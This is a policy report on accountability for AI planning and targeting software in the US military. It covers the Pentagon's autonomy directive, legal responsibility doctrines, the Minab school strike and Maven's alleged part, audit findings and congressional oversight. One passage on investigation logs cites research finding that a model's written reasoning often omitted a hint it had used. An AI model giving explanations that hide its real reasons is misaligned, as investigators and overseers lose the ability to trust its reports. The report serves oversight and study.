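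The Pentagon answers that the law already makes people responsible. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report, an official places responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself." This is correct, but the software still needs testing, because the brigade commander cannot discover a flaw in its training data the night before the crossing. The Pentagon tests missiles even though commanders are responsible for their lawful use too.

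The directive sets out how a weapon that attacks without further human intervention can get approval. It does not require a human operator in the loop, although the same official added that, under the directive, there has always been one.

A better objection is that "decision support" is too broad a category. It includes simple range calculators and even paper tables, and three senior officials could not review them all. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a narrower rule, which would treat the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when and what to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That rule would cover the complete plan for the drones and perhaps the ranked target list. But it would probably not cover the scheme of manoeuvre, so it would leave out much of the software that generates courses of action.

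A three-month review would also delay new commercial models two months past the Pentagon's 30-day target for putting them into use. If the new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one, soldiers would be worse off during those two months. But the directive already exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review while still requiring testing, and the Pentagon could apply the same procedure to software that ranks targets or assigns weapons. The directive also calls for automated testing tools whenever feasible, which would help when models change often.

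Software outside the directive may still come under other rules. The Pentagon left cyber capabilities out of the directive in 2023 because several other policies governed them, as Horowitz explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The same reasoning would justify leaving out planning software only if some other policy requires comparable testing.

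Not everyone who knows the directive well wants a big rewrite. Horowitz told NOTUS that its drafters designed the current version to adapt to new technologies, though he thinks it would be useful for Congress to put the central role of human decisions into law. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions.

### The June 2026 order for a new version

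On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Under the new version, the Pentagon is supposed to adopt AI deliberately and without undermining the chain of command. The update must also fit a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum criticizes earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", but it also calls for rigorous testing and reliable, controllable AI.

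It does not mention decision support. It holds commanders accountable at every level, but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not the quality of a military plan.

As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive. In mid-August, *DoW Directives*, the Department of War's official list, still dated the current version 25 January 2023. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without publishing it. It restricts access to some directives, including one from 2024 on a "Planning And Decision Aid System", although it is unclear from the title whether that system uses AI. Without a public text, nobody outside the government can check whether the new version covers decision support.

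The Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress. In Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, warns that such policies can be "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised". A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The House version of the annual defense bill would require the Pentagon to update the directive to cover military AI more broadly, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

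The memorandum also ordered a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, due in early September, and a set of standard methods for testing national security AI, due in early October. These two documents could matter more for planning software. Neither is specific to weapons, so they could apply to the brigade's software even if the new directive does not.

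## Who answers for a decision made on a machine's recommendation

The Pentagon's position is that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command. Investigators therefore know whom to question after a plan goes wrong, but not what those people must answer for or what consequences they could face.

Suppose the commander of the river brigade approves the plan that the software ranked first. The plan includes artillery fire on a building that the screen labels as an enemy command post. The building is a clinic, and the shells kill twelve patients. People can answer for this in four ways:

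- Explanation: the commander and the staff tell investigators what they knew, what they checked and why they chose this plan. They owe this even if nobody did anything wrong.
- Discipline: the commander's superiors can reprimand or remove the commander for poor judgment, without proving a crime.
- Criminal liability: a court, usually a court martial, can imprison someone if prosecutors prove every element of an offence, including the person's state of mind.
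- State responsibility: a country answers to other countries for what its armed forces do, and owes reparation for unlawful harm. Nobody has to identify a guilty individual first.

A state can compensate victims or discipline service members without convicting anyone of a crime. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, but it did not accept legal liability, and no court convicted any of the crew. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members but did not prosecute anyone.

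### Command responsibility and the reasonable commander

A commander who orders an unlawful attack can be liable for the order itself. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine about crimes that subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable if all of these conditions hold:

- The commander had effective command or control over the forces that committed the crime.
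- The commander knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known.
- The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or refer it for prosecution.

Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the statute, but customary international law contains a similar doctrine.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and software cannot commit one. If an artillery officer knowingly shells a clinic, a commander who had ignored earlier attacks of this kind could be liable. But if the software labels the clinic a military target and everyone sincerely believes it, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. For most software errors, the more important question is therefore whether the decision to attack was reasonable.

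The "reasonable commander" standard judges a decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. Its best-known source is the trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic, which ended in 1948. Rendulic had ordered the destruction of much of northern Norway because he thought Soviet troops were about to pursue his army through it. They were not, but the tribunal acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real to him when he decided.

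The standard excuses honest mistakes but not careless ones, because the available information includes what a commander could reasonably have found out. The brigade commander has a good defence if the clinic moved in yesterday and nobody reported it, but a much weaker one if a current map in the headquarters marks the clinic and nobody looked at it.

Planning software makes this harder to apply because it may hold far more information than anyone reads. Suppose the clinic is listed in row 48,000 of a database, but the screen shows only "command post". A prosecutor could argue that the commander would have found the clinic with one search. The commander could reply that the army bought the software so that commanders would not have to search the database themselves. The commander's argument is stronger if the army told commanders that the software had already checked its labels against the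 database.

The legal standard depends on what the commander knew, so a bomb site alone rarely shows whether an attack was lawful. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this law cannot give the public the legal clarity it wants immediately after an attack kills civilians.

### The responsibility-gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Applied to software that advises commanders, the argument goes like this:

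1. People are fully to blame for a harm only if they knew enough about what they were doing and had enough control over it.
2. The commander may not know how the recommended option arose, including what data it used and what alternatives the software dropped.
3. The developers know more about the software but do not control when, where or whether anyone uses it.
4. Nobody else had enough of both knowledge and control.
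5. So for some harms, nobody is fully to blame.

One reply is that commanders choose whether to follow a recommendation, and for that they need to know how reliable the tool is rather than how it works. A commander also cannot trace how a tired scout who glimpsed a radio mast concluded that it marked a command post. But a competent commander knows that scouts make mistakes and asks for a second report when lives depend on it. Not knowing how the software works is therefore a poor excuse if the commander could have learned how often it mislabels buildings.

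This reply is weaker if nobody has measured the error rate, or if the division ordered the brigade to use the software. A brigade commander under such an order did not really choose the tool, and more of the blame belongs to whoever required it without testing it.

Another reply is that people still have the duty to take precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whatever a system recommends. Feasibility depends partly on how much work a check takes, which can be little. At the Iran war's early rate of 460 targets a day, spending five minutes comparing each one with a recent satellite picture would take about 38 hours of work a day, or four officers on twelve-hour shifts. A headquarters with recent pictures could hardly call that impossible, although satellite pictures do not always show what people use a building for.

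Institutions can also assign responsibility in advance, for instance by naming one accountable person per engagement, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose. This would guarantee that somebody has to explain the decision. But being named does not give an officer knowledge of the software or control over it, and an officer who has to sign for software they cannot test or refuse is easy to scapegoat. The assignment is fairer if the officer can see the test results and has the authority to stop using the software.

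These replies refute only part of the argument. Blame requires knowledge and control when the penalty is prison, but neither is needed for a general to remove a commander or for a state to owe reparation. A commander's ignorance excuses only mistakes that reasonable checks would have missed. Developers don't control how the software is used, but they do control its design and what they tell the buyer.

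The weakest premise is that nobody else had enough knowledge and control to be held responsible, because it leaves out the officials who bought the software, skipped the tests or cut the number of reviewers. Even so, ten people can each make a small, excusable mistake, and those mistakes can together kill twelve patients, though it may be that none of the ten deserves a long prison sentence. This could already happen in any large headquarters before AI. Software makes it more likely if it adds people to the chain and nobody has to check the whole chain.

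### What developers and suppliers answer for

Suppose the company's tests showed that the software labels 3 percent of clinics as command posts. If the company told nobody, it is at fault whatever the commander did. If it warned the army and the army used the software without extra checks, most of the fault is the army's.

American courts offer victims little recourse against companies that supply military systems. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the dead sued the U.S. government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both because the deaths arose from wartime combat.

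*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a military helicopter, gives suppliers a further defence. It protects them from certain claims over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers that it knew of and the government did not. The first condition is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can specify in advance everything it will write. The disclosure condition gives suppliers a reason to report the dangers they know of.

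The Pentagon has more power over suppliers than victims do, because it writes the contracts. A contract can require the supplier to report known failures, keep old versions of the model and give investigators access. Without such terms, a supplier could plausibly refuse to show investigators how its product ranked the plans.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school was next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The investigative group Bellingcat analysed video and satellite images and found that an American Tomahawk missile hit the area, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike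 on the Minab school in Iran* (2026).

Sources differ on the death toll. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) put it at at least 165, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. A United Nations fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

The site had looked like a school for some time before the strike. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a satellite picture from 1 December 2025, three months earlier, that shows a wall around the school, people in front of it and what looks like new paint on the grounds.

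American officials have been slow to concede their country's part in the strike. President Trump at first blamed Iran, without giving evidence. On 11 March, the New York Times reported that a US military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the reported findings also cited outdated targeting data as a cause, which the organisation sees as a failure to take all feasible precautions. On 19 May, Admiral Cooper of Central Command said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). The military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility when The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) was published.

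The UN mission, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022 to investigate abuses in Iran, reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States had committed a war crime. Anzalone (2026), in Antiwar.com's *UN Report*, quotes the mission's conclusion that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. Recklessness means taking a known, serious risk, so the finding does not require that anyone wanted to kill children.

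Press accounts differ on which war crime the mission cited. Anzalone reports it as launching an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports it as directing an attack at a civilian object. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission also found grounds to believe that a strike in Lamerd on the same day was a war crime. The United States denies carrying out that strike.

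The mission is not a court and cannot punish anyone. Its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than the one required for a criminal conviction. The mission also could not make the United States explain. Shalev reports that it wrote to the US government three times and got no reply.

Lawyers disagree about how far the facts support criminal charges. A March analysis in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) argues that the failures were much worse than an ordinary mistake but would not necessarily meet the Rome Statute's wilfulness requirement. It describes a charge under Article 92 of US military law as more realistic, because prosecutors would only have to show that someone had a legal duty and culpably neglected it.

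The disagreement is partly over whether recklessness is enough for this kind of war crime. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, while the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in a case about attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. The disagreement is also factual, because a person can be reckless only about a risk they were aware of, and nobody outside the investigation can say whether the officers who approved the strike suspected that the building might be a school.

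### What is known about AI's part in Minab

American forces used AI to plan strikes in Iran. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports remarks by Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, at a Palantir conference on 12 March. Stanley said that the Maven Smart System combined intelligence, found the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action for strike units, including the direction of attack and the munitions. The war is therefore a real case of software generating courses of action, but his description does not show what the software did with the school.

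The most detailed allegations come from Bloomberg, whose sources took part in the internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary of their account, military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard site, and Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. The sources also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which also draws on Bloomberg, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

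Other sources deny that AI was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites people who attribute the strike to human error and old data. Semafor adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. In March, Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played a role, citing the investigation.

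Semafor's and Bloomberg's accounts could both be largely right. Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) explains that the site had changed and nobody had adequately updated the intelligence record, so the record could have been wrong before Maven used it. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that asking only whether AI mistook the school for a military target is too narrow, because AI can also amplify errors that people made earlier.

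The software could have mattered in several ways, each of which would leave different evidence:

- It made no difference. The site was already on a target list from years before, and the staff would have approved it anyway. Old target lists could show this.
- It passed on the error. Maven turned an old record into a new recommendation, and officers took that as a sign that somebody had checked the site recently. The screens they saw and their own testimony could show this.
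- It weakened the checks. Maven cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and nobody used the time saved to look at the site again. Staff rosters and approval times could show this.

Bloomberg's reporting about misplaced trust fits the second and third explanations better than the first, but it relies on anonymous sources describing an unpublished inquiry. It is too early to say what part, if any, AI played in the strike.

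Some of the people with the most to explain may never have used Maven. Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. According to Lawfare, a national security law site, the Pentagon had hired about 166 people after a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, which also called for using AI to lower the risk. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs the target database and its planned replacement, which is behind schedule. If the officer who approved the strike had only the old record and an assurance that it was current, the reasonable commander standard might clear that officer. The people who gave the assurance, or cut the staff who could have checked it, would still have to answer for what they did.

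The US investigation began in March and has been slow to produce public answers. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports, citing CNN, that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. By 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

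States have a duty to investigate attacks like this one. In July 2026, five UN human rights experts raised this duty with Israel over the joint campaign, in a letter published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026).

Central Command has meanwhile tightened its targeting procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, though these changes do not explain this strike. Verifying intelligence with AI could save lives if the AI compares records with new information, such as recent images or public maps, but it will confirm the same mistakes if it draws on the same outdated database.

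### What records an investigator would need

In 2024, a Central Command official said that machine learning had helped identify targets for American strikes in Iraq. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, notes that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from the strikes. These two facts do not show whether the software contributed to the casualty. For that, an investigator would need records of each step between the data and the strike:

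- Input data: a copy of every record as it stood that night, with its date. If somebody corrects "command post" to "clinic" the next morning and the database keeps only the new entry, it will look as if the commander ignored the truth.
- Model version: the exact model, settings and instructions. The company may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates.
- Options shown: the plans as they appeared on the commander's screen, including any warnings.
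- Options discarded: the plans the software dropped, and why. One of them might have avoided the clinic.
- Scores: the numbers behind the ranking and the weights that produced them.
- Edits: every change to a plan, and the person or program that made it.
- Approver: who approved the plan, under what authority, and which documents they opened first.
- Time: when each of these things happened.

A log of the brigade's plan might look like this:

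| Time | Event | Recorded source |
|---|---|---|
| 01:10 | Load building records from May 2024 and six patrol reports | Intelligence sergeant |
| 01:12 | Draft 31 plans and drop 28 that need a second floating bridge | Model version 4.2 |
| 01:13 | Show three plans, with scores of 7.9, 7.1 and 6.8 | Model version 4.2 |
| 01:29 | Add building 12 to the artillery targets in the top plan | (blank) |
| 01:34 | Approve the top plan | Brigade commander |
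| 02:00 | Fire on building 12, the clinic | Artillery battalion |

According to the log, the building records were too old to include the clinic if it opened in 2025, and the commander approved the plan five minutes after the target appeared in it.

Because of the blank at 01:29, the investigator cannot find out who or what chose the clinic. If an artillery officer typed it in, the investigator would ask what that officer had checked. If the software added it while revising the plan, the investigator would look to the testers, the developer and whoever approved the software for use. If it arrived over a data link from division headquarters, the staff there would have to explain it.

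The log also does not record whether the screen marked the new target as a change. If it did, the commander had a reason to ask about it; otherwise, the commander may have approved the plan without having read it since 01:13, before the clinic was added. Interviews might fill these gaps, but few people will remember months later who added one building to a list at around 01:30.

Commanders may object that detailed logs will make officers cautious about recording doubts, or will help the enemy if they leak. An army can limit who reads the logs and keep copies outside the unit. It should not leave the only copy with the supplier, which has an interest in what the logs show.

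Even a complete log does not show why the software ranked one plan above another, because the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since replaced, used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time. If the brigade's software wrote "building 12 shows heavy radio traffic", an investigator could check whether the traffic existed, but could not assume it was the reason for the recommendation.

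Experiments are better evidence. Suppose investigators run the brigade's model 200 times on the original data, and it recommends shelling building 12 in 190 of the runs. When they remove the old "command post" label and change nothing else, the number falls to 8. The label was then very probably decisive, whatever explanation the software produced. The same method could show whether Maven would still have recommended striking the school in Minab with an up-to-date record, if somebody kept the data and software version from that day.

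## What auditors and inspectors have found in the Pentagon

Unlike an investigation, an audit can start before something has gone wrong, and it usually examines an organisation rather than a single decision. Auditors compare documents, staffing data and what officials tell them with a standard, such as a law, a policy or a list of good practices. This is a good way to find out whether rules, trained staff, inventories and tests exist.

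An audit seldom shows whether a particular recommendation was sound. Suppose auditors visit the river brigade and find a written rule on who sets the weights, an officer trained on the software and a recent test report. The brigade would pass, but the software could still recommend sending tanks over a bridge that cannot carry them, because none of those documents covers that bridge. A brigade with terrible paperwork might also have a good plan. The audit is still useful, since errors are more likely to slip through where nobody has tested the software or trained its users.

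GAO's framework for auditing AI has four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. The performance principle comes closest to covering the quality of a plan, but the main reports on Pentagon AI from GAO and the Inspector General deal mostly with governance.

### GAO's review of "Responsible AI"

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The review was requested in a Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill. The approach is based on the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles and a 2022 plan with 64 tasks, including developing tools to apply the principles at each stage of a system's life. The CDAO provides the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out.

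GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, the Navy and Special Operations Command, and asked each about one use of AI. CDAO officials counted 378 uses across the department in February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher. The ten cases are therefore less than 3 percent of the total, and GAO warns that they cannot represent the rest. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives these results from the survey, which ran from June to August 2025:

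| Subject | Answers from the ten organisations |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said their system had none |

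The organisations gave these answers themselves, and an official who expects continuous monitoring may turn out to be wrong. The favourable answers are therefore weaker evidence than the unfavourable ones, which the organisations had little reason to invent. Nine said they had an oversight body or were setting one up, and four said they had identified no operational risks, so at least three had or were setting up an oversight body without having identified any such risks.

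Two of the comments that GAO collected are especially relevant to planning software. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news report on the review, reports the Marine Corps' response that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where staffs would do much of their war planning. The Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. A brigade that buys such a model may be unable to find out why it favours one kind of crossing in its rankings.

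The central effort was understaffed. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts in the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist, but the office had filled only three by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring. In April 2026, nearly four years after the plan came out, 29 of its 64 tasks were unfinished. That count treats a minor memo and a major testing tool as one task each, so it does not show how much the unfinished tasks matter.

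The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services are supposed to share information, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four organisations told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out what others did while it was building its own governance structure. The council has met since, but it still has no charter defining members' roles or how often it meets, and GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

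GAO recommended that the Pentagon issue a charter and address the office's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. EconoTimes reported on 24 October that GAO had set no completion date and that both recommendations were still open, which is unsurprising after ten days. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing.

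### Policies that arrive late

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (November 2024) was meant to cover both the office's policies and the AI products it buys and develops. The inspectors found the policies so far behind that they dropped the products from the evaluation and said they would consider evaluating them later.

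The deputy secretary of defense ordered a charter for the CDAO by 1 June 2022. Two years later, the charter, its accompanying instruction and the plan for carrying out the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy were all still drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination required and a shortage of staff to publish policies. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organisations that had merged into the CDAO in 2022. The drafts would have cancelled or absorbed six of those documents.

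As a result, the CDAO and the Pentagon's chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped. If the river brigade's planning software failed because of a network fault, each office could expect the other to fix it.

The CDAO neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. It disputed the finding that it had no approved plan, arguing that its guidance was already in use and did not need a separate signature. It then gave the inspectors the final guidance, and they closed the related recommendation. On AI policy more broadly, it conceded that the inspectors had made "a credible claim" that the Pentagon might not be getting the full benefits of AI.

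The CDAO's charter came out in November 2024, before the office got a new superior in August 2025. A second directive, which is to define how the rest of the Pentagon works with the CDAO on AI, has taken longer. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), whose recommendations GAO still tracks, records that in August 2026 officials were coordinating this directive and an updated charter and hoped to finish by April 2027.

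GAO's older recommendations show a similar trend, with the Pentagon much better at producing AI documents than at assigning people to carry them out. The Pentagon has carried out six of the seven recommendations in the 2022 review, mostly by writing strategies, roadmaps and definitions. The seventh, to settle who is responsible for what, remains open. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify which of its people worked on AI or which jobs needed AI skills. GAO lists two of that report's three recommendations as open and the third as partly addressed, though its latest entries date from September 2025.

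A closed GAO recommendation may concern a program that no longer exists. In 2022, GAO asked for a roadmap for the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. The Pentagon produced a roadmap, then discontinued the platform and adopted other tools. GAO reasonably closed the recommendation because those tools met the same need, but a count of closed recommendations would not show that the platform was discontinued.

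GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and three civilian agencies. It recommended that all four agencies require officials to collect lessons from these purchases systematically, and all four agreed. For example, if the Army discovered after signing a contract that its testers could not see which plans the software discarded, a record of that lesson could help the Navy avoid signing a contract with the same problem.

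### A new superior for the AI office

In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Feinberg moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. Until then the office had reported directly to the deputy secretary.

The department argues that a single chain of authority can move an AI system from research to use faster. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) quotes Feinberg's memo, in which he promises tighter links between research, engineering and deployment, and streamlined management and oversight. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said in a May 2026 interview that the change gave the office an opportunity "to move much more quickly" (Federal News Network, *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, 2026).

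Critics think the office has lost influence. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the CDAO's main predecessor, said that taking an organisation away from the deputy secretary tells the force "This isn't a priority." The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion" and cites the Defense Innovation Unit, which now runs Thunderforge, as a precedent. The unit once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that this had impeded its influence. Congress later had the unit's director report directly to the secretary.

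Shanahan's objection is about priority, but an office can lose rank and still deliver software quickly. The bigger problem for oversight is that the CDAO has conflicting duties, which it had before the move. It has to speed up the adoption of AI and also oversee whether the Pentagon uses it responsibly. If a test would delay a planning tool by two months, the office has reasons both to run the test and to skip it. Reporting to an official whose main job is developing technology probably strengthens the reasons to skip it.

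GAO's findings do not show that the reorganisation caused the failures in Responsible AI. The council stopped meeting months before the reorganisation and started again in the month it happened. The vacancies are a better example of possible harm, because officials linked them to the reorganisation.

### Cuts to operational testing

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is a separate check. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat, and made it report to both the secretary of defense and Congress. The armed services test their weapons in realistic conditions, and the office's staff, who do not work for the people who want the weapon to succeed, oversee those tests and judge the results.

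On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

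The office has since regained some posts, and the figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 in January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, because some ended or merged and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Before the cuts there were about two programmes per civilian post, and with 173 programmes and 45 posts there would be nearly four. Some posts are administrative, so each person who reviews weapons has more than that.

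GAO concluded in June 2026 that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight, although they had streamlined some processes. Staff said they had to cover more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. They also said weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented flaws. For about two months, staff had trouble getting test data because the order had stopped work under the contract with the institute that stored the data.

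Much of this evidence comes from employees whose office had just lost most of its posts, and GAO's published summary does not identify a weapon that reached troops with a flaw the office would previously have caught. But those employees are also best placed to know what they no longer have time to check. Hegseth's side has published less evidence. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on the armed services committees, wrote in a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026) that the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts, and asked who had calculated the savings.

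The services still run their own tests, but the cuts have deprived the Pentagon of a second opinion, which matters most when a service has already announced that its new system works. For example, an outside office with enough staff could have asked who judged the plans in the Air Force's experiments.

It has also become harder for the public to see what the testers find. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, and the lawmakers Warren and Norcross say that the office had removed all of its annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026. Warren and Norcross argue that this defeats the purpose of a law requiring unclassified reports. The passage they quote requires the director to send an unclassified version to Congress but does not mention a website, so the Pentagon might comply without making the reports public.

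### What this means for planning software

According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), the testing office's 2024 manual for AI-enabled systems requires test data that are independent of the supplier's training data. This rule is valuable for planning tools. If a supplier trained its software on 500 river crossings and the Army tested it on 50 of them, the software could score well by repeating what it had seen.

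Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, finds that each service still decides how much evidence is enough, including how many trials to run and which attacks to simulate. No service has to accept or even read another's test results. Security approval to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months, while the January 2026 AI strategy calls for new models within 30 days of release. A board can waive requirements case by case, but Courtney wants a standing certification process that every service would recognise. Shared standards would also help an overstretched testing office, whose staff would no longer have to work out what each service means by a pass.

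GAO found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's weapons-testing policies were also out of date. It called for involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds and getting continual feedback from users. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one that GAO still considers valid. According to Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had addressed none of the recommendations by 12 August 2026.

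Planning tools may also escape the testing office's oversight. In February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route for acquiring weapons. Staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use that route to avoid some tests. Public accounts of the cuts do not mention any software on the list that generates courses of action.

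### The audit that is missing

No known public audit specifically examines option generation. GAO's October review describes Maven only as software that finds and identifies objects in images and video, although a Pentagon official had said in March that it also generated courses of action. One of the ten surveyed uses involved AI agents, but the published answers cover oversight bodies, risks and monitoring, not the quality of any plan. The Inspector General may evaluate AI products, which would be a natural opportunity to examine planning software. Classified audits may also exist, since GAO's 2022 review was the public version of a sensitive report.

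An auditor would first have to find the systems. The Pentagon is exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other federal agencies must submit, as GAO notes, and its own count is incomplete. Much of the remaining work would be ordinary auditing that requires no knowledge of military tactics. The auditor would check which headquarters use the software, who set its weights, whether the commander approved them, and whether anyone keeps the plans the software discards.

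Judging the plans would take military expertise. GAO or the Inspector General could draw 50 past planning problems at random and give them to experienced planners who had not seen the software's answers. A second group could grade the planners' and the software's plans without knowing which were which. The results would give Congress an independent estimate of how often the software misses a flaw that a competent staff would catch, though they would not show how a battle would have gone.

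## How the US Congress has reviewed and tried to regulate these systems

No audit of planning software is on the public record, but Congress could order one. It could also require the Pentagon to test such software, or withhold funding until it does. In 2026, after the Iran war and a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, members of Congress proposed a range of rules for military AI. Most of the proposals concern weapons and targets, and few would cover software that recommends courses of action, such as where a brigade should cross a river.

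### What Congress can do

Members of Congress can question officials at hearings, require the Pentagon to report by a set date, attach conditions to its money, or write a rule into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027, which Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) reproduces, shows how the last three work. One section withholds funds until the Pentagon reports on its process for buying software and revises that process. Two others limit the travel money of the under secretary for research and engineering, who supervises the Pentagon's AI office. A travel limit has almost no effect on the armed forces, but it affects an official who can address the committee's complaint.

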